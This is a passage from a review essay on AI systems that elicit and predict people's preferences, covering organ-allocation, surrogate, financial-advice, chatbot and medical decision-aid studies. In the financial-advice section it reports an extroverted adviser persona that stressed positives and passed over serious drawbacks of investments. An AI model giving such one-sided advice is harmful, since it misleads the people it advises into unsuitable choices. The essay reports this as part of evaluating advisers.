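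Most of the errors were on close questions. The share of answers counted as correct rises to 91.2 per cent if the model is also allowed to score the person's choice up to 0.1 below the other option, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mistakes were therefore usually small, which matters for regret, but 91.2 per cent isn't a prediction rate, because either choice counts as correct when the scores are that close.

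The study did not test how well a single set of weights for everyone would predict people's answers, so it is unclear how much the individual weights contributed to the 75.8 per cent accuracy. On average, people put a weight of 0.37 on years of life and 0.28 on survival on the waiting list, leaving about a third for the other four outcomes. Those average weights alone might have predicted many answers correctly. But the weights varied a good deal between people (the standard deviation was 0.17 for years of life and 0.20 for survival), so the individual weights probably helped.

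Participants could also explain their answers in writing, and 13 did so at least once. Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict these 13 people's answers better than the weighted sum, which predicted 107 of 130 correctly. In the first design, the model was given the person's earlier answers and explanations. In the second, it was also given the fitted weights and the weighted sum's prediction. The third used the weighted sum when it clearly favoured one option and the second design otherwise.

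| Correct answers out of 130 | Answers and explanations | With the fitted weights as well | Weighted sum unless the options were close |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84 | 94 | 97 |
| Mistral 7B | 92 | 102 | 101 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95 | 103 | 101 |

The best model result, 103, is only four answers behind the weighted sum, and with 13 people that difference could easily be chance. But that model was given the weights. The best model given only the answers and explanations got 95, or 73.1 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for the weighted sum. That gap of 12 answers is less likely to be chance, though it too comes from 13 people.

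Arithmetic wasn't the reason the models failed, since the prompt listed which option was better on each outcome and by what share of its range. The models only had to work out how much each outcome mattered to the person and weigh the advantages accordingly. In the second design, they could have scored 107 by copying the prediction they were given. They were instructed to override it when the person's explanations or a clear pattern in the answers pointed the other way, but their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. GPT-6 Luna got six fewer close questions right than the weighted sum, although the researchers had hoped a language model would help with these, where the weighted sum is least certain. On the other questions, it got two more right.

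This doesn't show that reasons are useless. Some of the 13 people counted as giving explanations may have explained very little, since one comment was enough, and the experiment didn't test the language models without the explanations. The people who wrote something were also easier to predict: the weighted sum was right on 82.3 per cent of their answers, which implies 69.2 per cent for the 13 who wrote nothing. Writing may have made people more consistent, or more careful people may have been more willing to write.

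*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of kidney allocation, found a similar weakness in how language models learn from examples. Showing them 20 of a person's decisions hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent when people could also decline to decide, so the examples contained useful information about the person that the language models didn't extract.

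In the lottery experiment, by contrast, Claude learned roughly as much from 13 choices as the economic model did. The smaller number of attributes may explain this, since it is easier to notice that someone is cautious than to estimate six weights. The difference in models may also explain it, since Claude Opus 4.5 was a leading model with time to reason, while two of the three models in the heart study were small. A developer can avoid relying on the model to infer the weights by fitting them in a separate program, which takes very little computation once the person has made the choices.

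The heart study's participants were judging public policy rather than choosing their own treatment, and few are likely to have had a settled view on how many miles a donor heart should travel. They probably formed many of their preferences while answering. The ten test questions had the same format as the rest, so any distortion caused by the format would also affect the test answers. The sample was also unusual, since the 26 participants came from academic communities and 14 had doctorates. Another 22 people gave up before the end.

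The fitted weights could be reused for a decision nobody had been asked about. Zilberstein and colleagues used them to build an allocation policy to maximise the group's average utility. In simulations with records from 2019, it reached 95 per cent of the best possible score on that measure, compared with 66 per cent for the current American policy. But a policy that maximised only years of life and ignored the other five outcomes reached 92 per cent, so knowing which outcome people cared about most was enough for most of the improvement.

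### Patients and the relatives who speak for them

Relatives often have to make medical decisions for patients who can't speak for themselves, and their accuracy is a natural benchmark for predicting someone's choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined situations, for example after months in a coma, and surrogates guessed their answers. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time.

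Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than those assigned by law. More surprisingly, neither did surrogates who had explicitly discussed treatment preferences with the patient. This is some of the most direct evidence that talking about preferences may not convey them. However, these conversations were between relatives, who may have talked in general terms without discussing the situations in the test.

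Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. On the scenarios where they could apply the rule, it was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4 per cent of the time. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates did so much better than 68 per cent.

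An AI system could therefore score above 68 per cent without having learned anything about the patient, either because its questions were easier or because it predicts what most people want. To show personal fit, it would have to beat both the surrogates and a general rule on the same questions.

Existing AI results don't yet meet that standard. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 some of a person's choices between treatments and had it predict others. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, which Cheng describes as comparable to surrogates, although the surrogates answered different questions. In a test of how many examples it needed, GPT-4 was right 53 per cent of the time with five and 64 per cent with ten, and further examples added little. Learning was slower than in the lottery experiment, where two well-chosen examples worked as well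 as a written prompt. GPT-4 did better when the treatments differed more obviously, as we would expect if close choices are hard for any method to predict.

A team in Singapore is developing a tool that uses structured medical scenarios to learn how a person weighs longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. It then suggests treatments in new scenarios and shows which values led to each suggestion. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7 per cent of the time. That would be impressive if participants disagreed with one another about the scenarios, but not if a rule like the one above would have scored 85 per cent. The approach is still a sensible response to the evidence on surrogates, because it uses specific situations and looks for priorities that change between them, which a single set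 of weights would miss.

### Longer conversations

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews a test of free-form dialogue that collected far more from each person than the few dozen words people wrote in the lottery experiment. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. A language model then read each person's transcript, about 6,500 words long, and predicted their answers to other questions. The researchers divided the model's accuracy by how consistently the person gave the same answers two weeks later, so a score of 1 means that the model predicted people's answers as well as they repeated them.

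On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the score was 0.83 with the interview and 0.74 with only demographic facts such as age. Adding survey answers to the interview raised it to 0.86. On economic games, where people make choices about money, the score was 0.66. A long open conversation thus seems to be a better guide to people's opinions than to how they make tradeoffs, though the games may also be harder to predict from any kind of information.

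*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compared AI-led interviews, which can ask follow-up questions, with static ones, using the transcripts to predict how people would react to advertisements and product claims. Transcripts generally improved the predictions over demographic facts alone. The AI-led interviews produced richer answers than the static ones, but the researchers found no evidence that they predicted people's ratings or rankings any better.

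### Asking people to correct an inference

A choice shows what someone prefers but not why, which words can help explain. If Daniel picks one film over another, the reason could be its tone, pace, cast or something else. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested whether people could improve a model of their preferences by correcting the reasons it inferred for their choices. They recruited 450 people to judge moral dilemmas and 449 to choose films. Each person made 20 choices.

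A language model first wrote reasons for choosing each option in many sample pairs, then condensed them into ten attributes, which for films included emotional depth, humour and action. The researchers then fitted a weight for each attribute to a person's choices. To test whether the attributes mattered, they compared this model with one built on ten random combinations of the features a computer uses to represent the text. The model with named attributes predicted held-out choices better, by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films. As in the laboratory tests of crude weights, finding the right attributes brought a large gain in accuracy before anyone had described their preferences.

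Two further groups also saw three guesses after each choice, such as that they love emotionally rich films. One group could keep or remove each guess. The other could move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The software then looked for the weights θ that made this total as small as possible:

misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is large when the weights predict the person's choices badly. The second penalizes extreme weights. In the third, θ̄ stands for the weights implied by the person's feedback, and μ sets how strongly that feedback affects the result. The feedback has a large influence when there are few choices, and the first term dominates as choices accumulate.

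| Change in held-out accuracy from feedback | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping or removing guesses | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Choosing a level on the scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Feedback helped in three of the four cases, and it helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. After all 20 choices, the models with and without feedback had almost converged. For the dilemmas, the model predicted best with a smaller μ than the researchers had used during the experiment, so the live version had relied too heavily on what people said about themselves.

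The experiment suggests that an adviser could usefully start with what people say about their preferences and gradually replace it with evidence from their choices. It also casts doubt on checking a summary of someone's preferences by asking them whether it is right. In both domains, people preferred the summary that used their feedback to one based on their choices alone. Wojtowicz and colleagues found one of the strongest such preferences among people who kept or removed guesses about films, even though that feedback had not improved the predictions. Daniel might approve of an adviser's revised description of him even if the revision did not improve the adviser's recommendations.

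## Studies of people using elicitation systems

Experiments in which people use an elicitation system can reveal whether they abandon it after a few questions or trust it just as much when it is wrong. Either problem makes an adviser of little use, even if it predicts people's choices well. Researchers measure how much effort the system takes, how people rate it and, less often, whether it helps them decide.

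### Asking questions instead of waiting for a prompt

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether people convey more about their preferences when a language model questions them than when they write a description unaided. They call their method generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4, then a leading model, asked the questions and used the transcript to predict the person's later answers.

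The 388 participants each worked in one of three domains, judging which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like email addresses. The email task represents software design, where people disagree about unusual cases such as special characters.

Each person spent up to five minutes with a single method. GATE had three versions, in which GPT-4 generated open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, or examples for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. In the article domain, two further groups labelled real news articles as interesting or not. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each. A method's score depended on the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answers and on how quickly that probability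 rose during the five minutes.

Yes-or-no questions beat written paragraphs in all three domains, although the groups in the bread domain were too small to rule out chance. The other two versions of GATE beat the paragraphs less consistently. In the article domain, open-ended questions did significantly better than labelling examples. People also rated the mental demand of their task from 1 to 7, and generally found being questioned easier than writing, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

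The GATE study is good evidence that people can convey more about their preferences by answering questions for a few minutes than by describing them unaided. It does not compare conversation with an additive model, because GATE never builds an explicit model of the person's preferences.

Unaided descriptions can fail because people may misstate their own preferences. In the email domain, participants' written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

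Part of GATE's gain may come from learning common opinions rather than individual preferences. For example, someone who explains why a starving person may steal bread is also telling GPT-4 what most people think. People often agreed on the test questions, which on average divided them about as much as a question that 77 in 100 would answer the same way. Li and colleagues measured improvement over GPT-4 with no information about the participant, not over a prediction based on other participants' answers.

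The researchers also checked whether being questioned had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after using GATE with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and found no shift. That makes a strong push in one direction unlikely, but the comparison would not detect it if the questions pushed some people toward yes and others toward no.

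### Why the next study favoured comparisons

A year later, *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, which shares several authors with the GATE study, reported results that favoured structured elicitation. It tested OPEN, which chooses paired comparisons by expected information gain and estimates a weight for each feature. Groups of about 40 people answered questions for five minutes and then chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs. The score again rewarded methods whose predictions improved early.

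OPEN did best overall, but only when a weighted sum was used to predict people's choices. GPT-4's own predictions from the same answers to the comparisons were worse. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than comparisons of any kind, but still not as well as OPEN with a weighted sum.

The two studies can therefore both be right, because the best question depends on how the system uses the answer. If Daniel picks flat B over flat A, an additive model can conclude that his rent weight is below two thirds, while a language model may infer only that he likes short journeys. If he explains that he has to reach the nursery before it closes, a language model can work out that he needs a reliable train at five o'clock on weekdays, but a weighted sum of rent and commuting time cannot represent that need. OPEN could not use open-ended answers, so the experiment didn't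 test them with a weighted sum.

The type of test may also matter. OPEN's test questions were choices between two options, like its elicitation questions, while GATE's were judgments of single cases. The comparison with GPT-4 is dated, and a current model might learn more from OPEN's pairwise questions, as Claude Opus 4.5's results with lottery choices suggest.

Participants ranked the features by importance, and the researchers turned those rankings into weights with simple formulas. These weights predicted choices less accurately than the ones OPEN had learned. Predictions also got worse when the researchers kept the order of OPEN's weights but discarded their sizes.

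OPEN's language model also helped people convey their preferences. In one version, people saw each comparison as a bare list of coded features and had to interpret it themselves. They did significantly worse, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

People found all the methods about equally demanding. Some who answered open-ended questions complained that the chatbot repeated itself or seemed to have "its own 'agenda'". People's sense of how well a method had worked was unreliable. Those who answered comparisons that GPT-4 had chosen felt at first that the questions had covered their preferences well, but they rated the coverage much lower after seeing the test articles. Predictions of their preferences were no more accurate than with other methods.

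### When the adviser misunderstands the client

Someone who doesn't know a field can mislead an adviser without meaning to. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) studied this with 60 people at a university, who played investors with fixed preferences. Each read a 150- to 200-word narrative that implied three preferences, such as a wish for regular dividends or for companies that hold up in a recession.

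An adviser built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, interviewed each participant for about five minutes and wrote a summary of their preferences. It then discussed four companies with the participant, one at a time, and the participant ranked them. An expert had already scored each company by how many of the investor's three preferences it met.

For two of the three investors, the model identified about 80 per cent of the preferences, close to the 78 and 89 per cent that a human expert identified. For the third, who took risks on undervalued companies, the model identified only 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 89 per cent for the expert.

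Errors by the participants and the model compounded each other. Some participants confused growth shares with value shares, or companies that follow the economic cycle with companies that don't. The model sometimes recorded preferences that participants had never stated, especially when they were unsure or contradicted themselves. For example, a participant might ask for non-cyclical shares in the consumer discretionary sector, which is cyclical. The adviser needed to point out the conflict and ask which preference mattered more.

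The table shows the average rank correlation between the participants' rankings and the expert's, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. An interview counted as successful if the model captured most of the three preferences.

| Adviser | All participants | Interview succeeded | Interview failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not use the interview | 0.11 | not applicable | not applicable |
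| Used the interview | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Used the interview, extroverted persona | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Used the interview, conscientious persona | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

People ranked the companies significantly better with the personalised adviser than with the one that ignored their answers if the interview had succeeded, but tended to rank them in the wrong order if it had failed. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a misinformed adviser steers people towards unsuitable investments.

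That is plausible, but the published averages imply that only seven or eight of the 29 interviews behind the −0.23 figure failed. The participants' own confusion could also explain the result. Someone who mistakes a growth share for a value share will mislead the interviewer, and would probably rank the companies badly even without an adviser. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the adviser wrong preferences for some participants who had described theirs correctly.

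The participants hardly noticed whether the advice was personal. Both advisers began by interviewing them, but only one used the interview in its advice. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave "The advisor understands my needs" an average of 5.7 for the adviser that used the interview and 5.8 for the one that ignored it. Of seven ratings, only the one for providing the financial knowledge participants needed differed significantly. Being interviewed may be enough to make people feel understood.

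Another group of participants compared two personas and were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser than the conscientious one (5.5 against 4.9). Those whose interviews had both succeeded also reported more emotional trust in the extroverted adviser (5.2 against 4.7). The paper's abstract also reports greater satisfaction with it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

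The extroverted adviser also seems to have given worse guidance than the conscientious one, with a correlation of 0.12 against 0.26. Takayanagi and colleagues report no statistical test of this difference, so it may be due to chance. But the transcripts give some reason to think it is real, because the extroverted adviser used more positive words and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one gave a more balanced account. A chatbot could do the same to Daniel by praising flat A's rent and barely mentioning the journey.

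### Setting a preference with a slider

A user can also set a preference directly instead of answering questions. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot in which a single number controls how far the answers lean towards one end of a scale, such as budget or luxury. The software adds a pattern to the language model's internal activity as it writes, and the number sets its strength. The setting therefore affects every answer without appearing in the prompt.

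Fourteen people each used four versions of the chatbot to plan things such as a gift or a holiday. One version accepted only ordinary prompts, and another added a slider. A third set the number beforehand by asking the person to choose between pairs of answers two or three times. The fourth adjusted the number during the conversation, so that a complaint about high prices moved it towards budget. The table shows how closely the chatbot's answers followed the preference the person had stated at the start, and how closely they followed the number.

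| How the chatbot learned the preference | Correlation with the person's stated preference | Correlation with the number |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 0.11 | not applicable |
| Inferred from messages | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Slider | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Choices between pairs of answers | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The version based on paired choices fit people best, but its answers had almost no relation to the number those choices produced. One participant's choices set the chatbot firmly towards budget options, so they had to keep asking for luxury ones. Much of the good fit therefore probably came from people correcting the chatbot in words.

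The measure of fit also favours the slider, because participants had stated each preference as a number from 1 to 10 between two extremes, much as they would on the slider. By contrast, someone writing a prompt for a gift might say a lot about the recipient and nothing about the price.

People's ratings of satisfaction, control and willingness to use the chatbot again did not differ significantly between versions, though with 14 people the study could have detected only a large difference. No one gave the plain chatbot their highest rating for future use. Six people favoured the slider, five the version that learned from messages and three the one based on paired choices. In interviews, some said they wanted to control the setting themselves, while others preferred to talk and let the chatbot work it out. One participant disliked the idea that the chatbot might attribute to them a preference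 they didn't have.

A slider from budget to luxury also isn't a weight, because it records how expensive the suggestions should be but not how much more Daniel would pay to get home half an hour earlier.

### Turning descriptions into utilities

A hybrid system can let people write freely and still produce the numbers a formal method needs. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked 781 workers on Prolific, a platform for paid studies, to describe the tasks they like and dislike. The workers then ranked 50 tasks that varied in pay, length and content.

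A language model turned each description into utilities by answering standard gambles on the worker's behalf. The best outcome in each gamble was the worker's top-ranked task, and the worst was the task the model judged to fit the description least.

The descriptions included details that a designer could easily leave off a list of attributes. One worker had no webcam set up, another worked mostly on a phone, and a third avoided any task about animals after an earlier one had shown upsetting images without warning.

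The rankings were less informative than they looked. Each list of 50 tasks started in random order, and fully sorting it would take about 39 moves, but the workers' final lists were only about 19 moves from the starting order. Most people had put their favourites at the top and left the middle almost untouched. Business students did much the same with a list of 31 projects, even though the ranking determined what they would work on for a semester.

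This makes the rankings a poor standard for judging the model. The model's utilities agreed with them far better than chance, and agreed more closely for workers who had made more moves. Rusak and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which 704 of the workers returned two days later and picked their favourite from up to three tasks. Each task came from a different way of sharing out the 50 tasks among 50 people:

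- In the single application, each person applied for one task, and a random draw decided who got it if several people had applied.
- In the random queue, people took turns in random order, and each got the highest task on their own ranking that was still free.
- In the artificial market, a program allocated the tasks using the language model's utilities.

When the 50 people had different tastes, about 45 per cent of workers preferred the task from the single application and about 35 per cent preferred the one from the queue. When they had similar tastes and competed for the same tasks, the queue, which used people's own rankings, became the most popular. The single application's share fell to about 30 per cent, and the market's share rose substantially.

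Rusak and colleagues conclude that workers prefer the language model's matches when competition is heavy, but the result is weaker than that because the queue still came first. The market and the queue also differ both in how they allocate tasks and in how they learn preferences. A better way of allocating tasks could therefore make up for less accurate utilities, or more accurate utilities could make up for a worse way of allocating tasks.

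The experiment also did not compare free text with a good structured method. Its structured method was ranking 50 items, which is tedious. A few questions about how much extra pay would make up for another ten minutes of work might have taken less effort than either the ranking or the description.

### Words that people can correct

Wojtowicz and colleagues combined the two methods in the opposite order in their film and moral-dilemma experiments. Software first inferred people's reasons from their choices, and people then edited those reasons.

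Participants then rated individual predictions about new pairs of options. The researchers chose pairs on which the models with and without the edits would usually disagree. Participants gave higher ratings to the predictions that used their edits, even in the one case out of four where the edits had not improved overall accuracy. Their preference for the edited summary of their tastes was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas.

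With its weights described in words, the model's ten named attributes predicted choices at least as well as ten unnamed ones that a standard statistical method had selected to capture as much variation between the options as possible. An adviser can therefore use attributes that people understand without losing accuracy, at least in these two domains. However, it needs some trial data from each new domain to decide how much influence the edits should have.

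### Which question to ask when

Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, studied how people's preferred type of question changes during a conversation. They showed 328 people eight scripted conversations in which the user's wishes ranged from vague to specific. For each conversation, participants chose between a reply that asked about an attribute, such as a film's genre, and one that offered particular items to choose from.

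Most people preferred questions about attributes when the user's wishes were vague. As the wishes became more specific, the share preferring questions about particular items rose steadily and eventually exceeded the share preferring attribute questions. Only 21 per cent considered attribute questions effective in every situation, and 25 per cent said the same of item questions.

In a later exercise with similar results, annotators looked at about 2,000 points in real conversations about films where the recommender needed to learn more. They chose a reply that combined attributes with items for nearly half of these points. Attribute questions were more common early in the conversations, and items were more common later.

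This order makes sense for flats because an adviser needs to know roughly where Daniel works and what he can afford before it can choose two useful flats to compare. After that, it learns more about his tradeoff from a choice between flats A and B than from another general question.

Xia and colleagues measured which replies people liked, not which ones led to better recommendations. The participants were also reading someone else's conversation, and a person struggling to answer a question about attributes might ask for examples much sooner.

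### Evidence from practice

Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026) evaluated an aid for choosing treatment for a chronic joint disease that begins in childhood (*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*). Patients complete a structured questionnaire about their preferences, and OpenAI's o3 model uses their answers and medical history to suggest a treatment.

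Three rheumatologists rated the aid's output for ten anonymised cases, giving 30 ratings on each measure. They rated the output acceptable 97 per cent of the time for both safety and acknowledging what the patient had said, but only 70 per cent of the time for the choice of treatment and 60 per cent for factual consistency.

Advice can acknowledge a person's preferences without suiting that person. In the five cases with the lowest scores for facts or treatment, the aid still scored at least "acceptable" on average for acknowledging the patient's input. In three of these cases, it recommended methotrexate to patients who had already taken it, when the doctors wanted a stronger treatment. An adviser could likewise write that Daniel values a short journey and then recommend flat A. To detect this, raters would have to check whether the recommendation changes when the person's preferences change.

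The study also lacked an agreed right answer to compare the aid's advice with. The aid recommended the same treatment as each rheumatologist in one case out of ten, and the treatment the patient had actually received in two. The rheumatologists agreed with one another in at most one case. The aid's low agreement with them therefore does not show that it was worse than a doctor, but their disagreement leaves no firm standard for judging its advice to be good.

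The 34 patients saw the aid mainly as preparation for an appointment. Several valued the questionnaire itself, which one described as "prompting reflection" on things they had not been thinking about. Others worried about seeming to doubt the doctor and expected the aid to help them speak up. The patients were less confident about the recommendation. When asked whether the aid would help them choose a medicine, 52 per cent answered "maybe", and the group rated it least useful for choosing next steps. One patient warned that people's trust in generative AI could create tension with doctors. These were all expectations about future appointments rather than reports of decisions made with the aid.

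Shopping assistants already advise people who are spending their own money. In *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (2026), Broderick reports research finding that consumers reject about six in ten of the products these assistants suggest. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of fit, because someone who views five sensible suggestions for a flat and rents one has still rejected 80 per cent of them. People also accept bad suggestions, as the investors' trust in the extroverted adviser illustrates.

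A randomised trial would be more informative. A shopping or letting site could randomly assign customers to either open conversation or tradeoff questions that feed an additive model, using the same language model and listings for both. It could compare how many people finish, how many return what they bought or move out early, and how many would make the same choice again. None of the studies described here did this. GATE and OPEN came closest, but their participants judged test cases and did not have to live with the results.
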